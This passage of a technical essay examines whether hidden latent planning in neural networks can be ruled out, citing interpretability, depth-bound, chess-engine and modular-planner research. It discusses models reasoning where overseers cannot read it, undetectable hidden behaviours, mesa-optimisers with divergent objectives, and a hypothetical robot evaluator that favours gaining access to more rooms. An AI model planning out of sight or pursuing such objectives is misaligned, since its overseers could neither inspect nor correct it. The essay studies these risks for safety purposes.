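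The 10.5% result also leaves open whether the network does other planning. Some of the 37 channels have known short-term functions, such as selecting the next move, so losing them would do some damage even if none contained a second plan. The test also erased only information from earlier steps, so it could miss a process that plans afresh at every move. Even for a network with 96 channels, the evidence shows where most of the long-term plan is stored, but not that there is no other plan.

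The same approach would be far harder in a language model. Researchers would have to inspect millions of features instead of 96 channels, and text has no equivalent of a board on which to draw a plan.

### Training models that are easier to explain

To make the model itself simpler, researchers at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is good evidence that the circuits are real, but such a circuit can still leave out a backup mechanism that needs some of the same parts.

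A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tries to explain single weights. This suits a completeness claim better than explaining circuits, because one weight can do different jobs in different circuits, and a circuit found on one set of prompts may show only one of those jobs. The paper finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Together with the zero weights, which need no explanation, these make up a large fraction of all the weights. To prove that nothing else in the model plans, researchers would also have to explain the remaining weights or show that they can't contribute to planning.

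The more serious problem is that companies don't deploy these sparse models. The OpenAI researchers propose training a sparse model and "bridges", linear maps that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They train the bridges so that computation passing through a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. This could help researchers find mechanisms in the dense model. But good average predictions don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, so a proof about the sparse model wouldn't carry over to the dense one.

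### Using explanations to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove something about its behaviour without running every input. Their theorems have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where M(t) is the model's output on input t, l is the right answer, f is a score such as accuracy, and E is the average over all inputs. The proof has to establish the bound b for the exact weights of the model.

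The researchers tested the method on very small transformers, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all and compare the results with those of shorter proofs.

Each model's attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One of the shorter proofs uses this by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers, then deriving a bound for all the others.

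The table gives averages over 151 trained models:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Analyse the paths through the network separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its bound is much weaker. The models are equally accurate in every row. The bound falls because the shorter proofs depend more on the explanation, which doesn't fully match what the models do.

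A proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe this as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take the values that lower the model's score the most. An unexplained component therefore weakens the conclusion of a compact proof, whereas in a failed search it adds nothing to the list of findings and is easy to ignore.

Worst-case errors add up quickly. Suppose that 10,000 components each add an unexplained error of 0.1 to the score of some word, in either direction at random. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically around 10. But a proof that can't establish how the errors combine has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 1,000. If the right word leads by 50, the model will almost always choose it, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors without any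 known structure as a key obstacle, which they encountered in one-layer models.

These theorems also concern outputs, whereas latent planning is a property of internal states. A proof that a model rhymes at least 95% of the time could hold whether the model plans or improvises. To exclude other planning, researchers would need to prove something like the claim that, for every prompt, changing any part of the internal state outside the known mechanisms changes the probability of later words by at most some small amount. Gross and colleagues prove nothing of this kind. Current dictionaries leave so much of a large language model unexplained that the worst-case bound would almost certainly be too loose to rule out other planning.

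For now, compact proofs are more useful for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use and notes that the explanations can come from any method. If two accounts of a rhyme circuit yielded proofs of similar length, the account with the tighter bound would be more faithful.

### What limited depth rules out

A transformer with 60 layers has to produce each token in 60 successive rounds of computation. It can do many calculations in parallel within a round, but this may not help when each step depends on the result of the one before. This limits any planning a model can do between one token and the next, including forms of planning no one has found.

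Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this limit precise. They represent a network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last two totals. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The depth of a network f is then

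Depth(f) = min_C (length of the longest path through C)

where C ranges over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could give almost any function a low depth. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, which is the kind of bound required for a claim of absence. The bounds for Gemma 3 range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. An automatic calculator takes only a few seconds and doesn't need the trained weights, but its bounds are about 28% higher.

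Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow slightly different operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For an invented model with 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling d would add only 240. This is why companies can build much larger models without making them much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a chain of thought above 17,000.

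Complexity theory connects a network's depth with its ability to plan. One standard planning problem is the Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new situation with some probability and may bring a reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied its complexity in 1987. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits can't solve this problem in general if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

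This kind of hardness result supports claims that other planning is absent, because it limits every possible mechanism at once. Other hardness results weaken such claims by showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot feasibly be found by inspecting a model. No efficient inspection method can therefore rule out hidden behaviours in every network.

The depth result describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how large a problem a model with a depth of 5,000 can handle. It is also about solving every case, which a hidden planner doesn't need to do to matter. Sokoban, for example, belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder in the worst case (PSPACE-complete), yet a network with nine layers of sequential computation per move plays it well.

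Depth also doesn't directly limit how far ahead a model can plan, since a shallow network could in principle plan many moves ahead if the problem divides up well. Suppose a network has represented which squares of a maze connect to which neighbours, and can join two known stretches of path into a longer one in each round. The longest stretch doubles every round, so after 20 rounds it could cover 2²⁰, or about a million, moves. The network would need enough width to store all the stretches, which is realistic only for small mazes.

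The plans researchers have found are shallow, so a cap on depth doesn't rule them out. Choosing "accountant" early enough to write "an" doesn't take thousands of dependent steps, and in Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme is already present at the newline about halfway through its layers. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning inside one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this lets a model reason more without writing it down, while its depth stays the same.

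### How written reasoning and recurrence raise the limit

A chain of thought lets a model take many more steps in total, because each new token starts another forward pass. But it doesn't increase the opaque depth, because the result of each pass has to go through a token before the next pass can use it.

Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model originally learned to imitate human text and its designers haven't since given the tokens a different kind of meaning. A chain of thought that became garbled during later training still counts as readable. They chose this rule so that developers can work out the depth before training starts. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through text, but researchers still have to test whether the text reveals the plan.

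Other designs carry activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. The table applies the rules of Sheffield and colleagues to the invented 60-layer model:

| Design | Opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that writes its reasoning | 4,920 |
| The same layers repeated four times before each token | 19,680 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, in which each pass hands its final activations to the next | 4,920,000 |
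| Activations kept in a long-term memory that the model can reread and rewrite | No fixed limit |

The Sokoban network shows how recurrence can help with planning. It computes only nine layers per move, but it carries its path channels over to the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues report that, in earlier work, the network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it was given the first view of the board ten times, which gave it extra steps before its first move.

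Frontier models may already use recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, repeats some of its layers. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited this repetition to keep the model's reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from the third row of the table. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture, so outsiders can't calculate the depth. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it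 further.

### Replacing everything at one position

Depth limits provide little evidence about whether a model plans its next ten words. To test for such short plans, researchers can use activation patching to swap the model's whole state at a token, instead of a few chosen features. The residual stream at a given layer contains everything that the layers above it receive at that position. Replacing it therefore replaces every plan held there, including plans that no dictionary feature represents and that would be inside an error node.

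Suppose researchers run a model on a prompt ending in "fright" but replace its newline state with the one from a prompt ending in "fear", and the second line still rhymes with "fright" as often as before. They can conclude that, for these two prompts, the difference between the two newline states has no detectable effect on the rhyme when the rest of the context stays the same. They can do this without understanding either state, which is a major advantage over searching with a dictionary.

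The result depends on how many layers are swapped at the newline. Later positions read from the newline at every layer, so swapping it only at layer 33 leaves intact what they read in the first 32. Ma and Rui avoided this problem by swapping all the layers at once, but the confidence intervals for the models that showed little or no effect reached as high as 14%, so a modest effect is still possible.

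Backups are a more difficult problem. If the model can also get the rhyme from the last word of the first line, the two positions will indicate different rhymes after the swap. If the model always uses the last word in such cases, the swap will have no effect, even if the newline holds a complete plan. Researchers would have to replace several positions together to find such a plan, and a 20-token prompt has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, possible sets of positions.

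Replacing all 20 positions at every layer is the same as running the other prompt, so the rhyme must change to match that prompt. The information that determines the rhyme has to be somewhere in the prompt, because the model has no other input. It is more useful to find out which sets of positions can redirect the rhyme, and whether any of them held a plan or only a copy of the rhyming word.

A swap also reveals only differences between the two runs. If both opening lines lead the model to plan an ending about sleep, exchanging their states leaves that plan in place. Researchers could take replacement states from many unrelated texts, which would make a null result more convincing. But these states would also differ in subject and grammar, so if the output changed, it would be hard to tell whether a plan caused the change.

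Counting rhymes would miss a plan for the poem's tone or for a word in the middle of the line. A better test would compare the model's probabilities for every later word with and without the swap.

A positive result can be ambiguous too, as an experiment on the Sokoban network shows. The network has two kinds of memory, the hidden state and the cell state. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the whole cell state to its average value at the start of every move, performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels. The hidden state, which contains the path channels, is therefore essential. But the network would never normally be in a state averaged over many boards, so part of the failure could be general damage. Replacing the hidden state with states from other levels would be a fairer test.

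Swapping whole states takes little work compared with reverse engineering or a formal proof, since it needs only one extra run for each combination of position and replacement state. If researchers tested every set of positions on a short prompt with many replacement states, they could come close to excluding any hidden plan that affects the outputs they measured on that prompt. They would then have to repeat the tests for each new prompt. There would be far fewer sets to test in a system where information about later steps could travel only through one known place.

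## What does a modular design guarantee about planning?

In a modular design, a separate component with defined inputs and outputs does the planning, so engineers know where to look for it. A planner of this kind usually works in a loop:

1. A perception module turns observations into an estimate of the current state, s₀.
2. A search procedure proposes a sequence of actions, a₁ to a_T.
3. A world model W predicts the state that follows each action, sₜ = W(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).
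4. A cost function C scores the predicted states.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 for other sequences and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, C(s₁) + … + C(s_T).
6. An actuator carries out the first action, and the loop starts again from the new state.

For example, a robot might predict that one corridor takes 40 seconds and another takes 25 but passes a staircase. If the cost function adds 60 seconds for a staircase, the robot takes the first corridor. An engineer can see why from the two totals, 40 and 85.

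In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposed a general architecture along these lines. It has six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor that looks for good action sequences, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task. LeCun's slides from that April (LeCun, 2022) also include a reactive mode, in which a policy module computes an action directly from the current state.

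*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) divides the work between a language model, which suggests plans, and separate critics and verifiers, which check them. A related article, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), recommends that the verifier certify the final plan and prompt the language model to try again when a plan fails.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a priority but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that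 agents learn both a predictive model and a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse.

### What holds by construction

Because people wrote the search procedure, they know some things about it without studying any activations, provided the software works as written:

- They know how it generates and compares options.
- They can log every option, with its predicted results and scores.
- They can limit how many steps ahead it goes and which actions it may consider.

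With three possible actions at each step and a limit of five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 complete sequences and 363 predicted states across all steps. A log of those states would contain everything the search could have considered, but nobody can make such a log for latent planning in a language model.

A verifier gives a different kind of guarantee, about the plan rather than how the system found it. If the verifier and its world model are correct, an approved plan meets the specification even if the language model planned in ways nobody detected. This could make latent planning harmless without ruling it out, but only if the specification covers everything that matters. Suppose someone asks for a trip that costs under £500 and arrives before noon. Twenty itineraries qualify, and the language model always suggests the one with a particular airline. The verifier will approve it because the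 specification doesn't mention airlines.

The claim that a modular system does no other planning needs a further premise:

1. The search procedure is the only component that anyone designed to plan.
2. The learned modules do not plan.
3. Therefore all the system's planning takes place in the search, where engineers can log it.

The first premise is a fact about the design, but the second is an empirical claim about trained networks. Calling a network an "evaluator" doesn't establish that claim, because training favours any computation that produces good evaluations, which may include working out what happens next. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that every module except the actor and the "intrinsic cost" (a fixed part of the cost module) is a deep network trained with gradient descent, so the second premise covers most of LeCun's architecture.

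### Lookahead in a network built for search

Chess engines are a good test of the second premise, because many of them combine a written search with a learned network. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains for this type of system, the network has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses both:

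1. From the current position, the search follows the moves with the highest value of Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its policy probability, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant.
2. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. The search passes this value back along the path and updates Q for every move on it.
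4. After many repetitions, the engine plays the move that the search tried most often.

Training teaches the policy head to match how often the search tried each move, and the value head to predict the final result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this as folding the experience of search back into the network. The network therefore has to produce in one pass an answer that took the search hundreds of steps, and one way to do that is to look ahead internally.

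Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead. They ran the network without the search, so it chose each move in a single pass. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model. On its own, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

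From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, the researchers selected about 22,500 that the chess network Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle has a best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. They then made a small change to each board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Using activation patching, they copied Leela's internal state on the altered board into its run on the original board, one square at a time.

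The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The log odds fell by only 0.55 on average when the researchers patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting one number in its attention pattern to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together. A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

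This is strong evidence of a lookahead mechanism, since a representation of a later move influences the choice of an earlier one. The mechanism doesn't exactly fit Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, because the network keeps nothing from one position to the next and computes the third move again from the new board. But the second premise is still doubtful, because the network computes future moves, which the design assigned to the search.

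Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical puzzles that the network solves, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network represents the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compared the two moves' consequences. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

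In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues looked for parallel processing in a newer Leela network. They used sparse dictionaries for the MLP and attention layers to list the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves. The two lists overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features, and by only 1.63% when the network clearly preferred one move. This suggests that the network processes candidate moves largely separately. However, the policy head scores each move from the two squares it involves, so one would expect fairly separate features even without lookahead. Cruz's experiment is better evidence that the network compares lines.

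### When the network and the search disagree

A module can look ahead even when its output gives no sign of it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read the top-ranked move from each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The lookahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over attacking ones, and steering the network against this shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

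Sandmann and colleagues then ran the full engine on the same puzzles, with the search switched on:

| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles with the right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

This supports modular designs, because a written search can overrule a module's first choice. But the search depends on the value head, which belongs to the same network, and it has no independent way to correct the value head's errors. The value head did help the search correct the policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's own choice. The search failed on 49 puzzles when the researchers ran it with its training settings, and in most of these the value head had rated the winning position as losing.

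Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, studied how much of what a hand-written component does ends up in the network. They trained AlphaZero-style systems to play Go and Gomoku (a game where players try to get five stones in a row), with and without a hand-written guide that directed the search to urgent moves. They then tested all the systems without the guide to see how often each made a necessary defensive move. In Gomoku, systems trained without the guide made the move 13.8% of the time, and those trained with it 26.3%. In Go, the rates were 0.6% and 33.8%. With the guide switched on, all the rates were close to 100%.

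The network had learned a substantial part of the behaviour, although most of it still depended on the guide. This shows that behaviour can move from a written component into a learned one. It does not show that long-range planning moves this way, because the experiment concerns immediate threats and the systems still ran a short search during testing.

### How hidden lookahead extends a logged plan

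Suppose engineers limit a chess search to five moves and log everything it does. An evaluator scores the final positions, and it has learned to anticipate three moves beyond them. The search compares two lines:

| Line | After five moves | Three moves later | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One pawn ahead | Loses the queen | 0.2 |
| B | Level | Wins the opponent's queen | 0.9 |

The engine chooses B. The log contains both lines and both scores, but not the queen captures that explain the scores. The engineers set a limit of five moves, but the system's effective horizon is 5 + 3 = 8 moves.

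Researchers could check the evaluator's scores by extending the logged search. With 30 legal moves per position, three more moves would add 27,000 sequences to each line, or about 160 with the best possible pruning. Even if the deeper search matched those scores, it wouldn't prove that the evaluator had looked ahead, because it might have recognised a pattern that often wins a queen.

Lookahead in the policy can also affect what the log contains. In the selection formula, an untried move has n = 0. If c is about 1.7, Leela's default starting value, and the move's policy probability is 0.1%, the second term is only about 0.05 after 800 tries of other moves. The search may never try the move, in which case the log won't show what would have followed it.

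The Leela results only partly support the example, because the experiments on future moves measured the network's choice of move, which comes from the policy head. The value head uses the same 15 layers and might well use the same lookahead, but showing that would need a separate test.

### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a more general worry that training, which is an optimisation process, might produce a network that runs an optimisation process of its own. It calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, defines a mesa-optimiser as a learned model that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies according to an explicit objective. One problem is that a mesa-optimiser might appear when nobody wanted one. A separate problem is that its objective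 might differ from the one used in training.

Leela is more relevant to the first problem. Its network looks ahead although nobody programmed it to, and Cruz found signs that it compares lines of play. But these studies don't identify an internal objective, let alone one that conflicts with winning. The late layers' preference for safe moves does conflict with the training target on forgotten puzzles, where the search would have given an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. However, a habit of playing safe isn't the same as a goal that the network plans towards.

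A module with its own objective would have less freedom in a modular system, since it could affect actions only through its outputs. But it might not need to plan to pursue that objective. Suppose a household robot's evaluator gives a small bonus to states where the robot has access to more rooms. The search code would then find ways to get that access. All the planning would happen in the search, and the log would contain every step, but the purpose of the plans would come from the evaluator. So even a valid proof that there was no other planning would not show what the logged plans were for.

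The 2019 paper describes its work as speculative. It suggests that if engineers can find a way to prevent mesa-optimisers, doing so may be better than trying to give mesa-optimisers the right objective.

### Restrictions that could restore the guarantee

Engineers can restrict the learned modules to give them less ability, or less reason, to look ahead. The most complete solution is to write a module by hand. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) explain in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that traditional chess engines combine tree search with a handcrafted evaluation function. If a function only adds up the values of the pieces, anyone can confirm that it doesn't look ahead. Most modern engines instead use a neural network designed for fast updates, which suggests that a purely handcrafted evaluator makes an engine somewhat weaker.

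A shallower network has fewer layers available for any planning within a single pass. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified is in layer 12, so a six-layer network couldn't contain that mechanism in the same form, though it might learn a shorter one.

A model with fewer layers could perform much worse. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of Leela that chose their moves from different layers. The version that used 11 layers had an Elo rating of 1,082, the one with 14 layers had 1,670, and the full network had 2,268. These results probably exaggerate the loss, because Leela's early layers learned to prepare information for later ones. A network trained from the start with fewer layers would probably play better than a truncated one. But other evidence also suggests that strong play relies on deeper layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention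 Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied a network that plays at different skill levels without search, and found that its processing of knight forks moves to deeper layers as the level rises.

A narrow interface limits how much information one module can pass to another. With 30 choices per move, there are about 24 million possible five-move plans, so an evaluator that returns one of 256 scores can't specify one of them in a single call. Its score can still depend on a plan, as in the example of the two queens. A narrow interface therefore makes it harder for modules to share a hidden plan, but doesn't prevent a single module from making one.

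Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes all six modules of LeCun's architecture as differentiable, so training signals can pass between them. The configurator can also set up the other modules, possibly by adjusting their parameters. Removing these connections would make the modules easier to check separately, but the system would lose the benefits of training them together and adapting them to each task.

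If a module has no memory between calls, it can't carry a hidden plan forward in its activations, as the Sokoban network does. But it can still look ahead within a call, as Jenner and colleagues found in a version of Leela's network that receives only the current board. A module without memory might also arrive at the same plan at every step, because that plan still suits the situation. The module has to repeat computation, and the lack of memory can make some tasks impossible, for example when a robot has to remember what it saw behind a door that is now closed. Engineers could keep such information in a separate memory that people can read.

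Finally, engineers could change what training rewards. Both of Leela's heads learn from targets that favour foresight, because one target is the game's final result and the other comes from a search. Engineers could instead train an evaluator to predict only the balance of pieces after the next move. This training would do little to encourage looking further ahead, but the evaluator might still do so if it helped with the immediate prediction, as features for a planned noun help a language model choose between "a" and "an". By the estimates above, the written search might also need to examine between 160 and 27,000 times as many positions to replace three moves of internal lookahead.

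These restrictions are more convincing in combination. A shallow evaluator without memory, trained on immediate results and limited to one score per call, would have little opportunity to plan, and its training would do little to encourage planning. Whether a system built from such modules would perform well enough depends on the task.

### Modular design and interpretability

A modular design can greatly reduce what researchers have to check. In Leela, the main uncertainty is about one network with 109 million parameters and known outputs, whereas a plan in a large language model could be at any token position and in any layer. Chess also makes features easier to test, because researchers can use the rules to check feature labels independently. For example, Lin and colleagues confirmed that one feature responds to the opponent's knights with 100% precision and recall. *Chessformer* (2026)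 reports that features from a cross-layer transcoder trained on another chess network are easy to interpret, partly because researchers can link each activation to a square.

Even so, a log of the search doesn't record what happens inside the network, so researchers still need interpretability there, and its usual gaps remain. Lin and colleagues found a feature for the starting square of the network's preferred move. It was right 88.0% of the time when active, but it was active in only 1.7% of the cases where it should have been. Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela's network looks ahead, but they couldn't describe exactly how.

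Interpretability can be applied to systems people already use, including language models with no separate planner. An LLM-Modulo framework can also use an existing language model, and it adds a useful check on the plans the model suggests. But the model stays as large and hard to inspect as before, so the framework does little to show whether the model does other planning.

The world model is also one of the hardest parts of a modular planner to build, but in chess it is just the rules of the game. A planner for everyday tasks would need a learned world model that predicts how people will respond to its actions. Because people plan, an accurate world model would often have to work out what they intend to do several steps ahead. Restricting it to a shallow network or a short horizon would remove some of this unwanted lookahead, but would also make its predictions less accurate.
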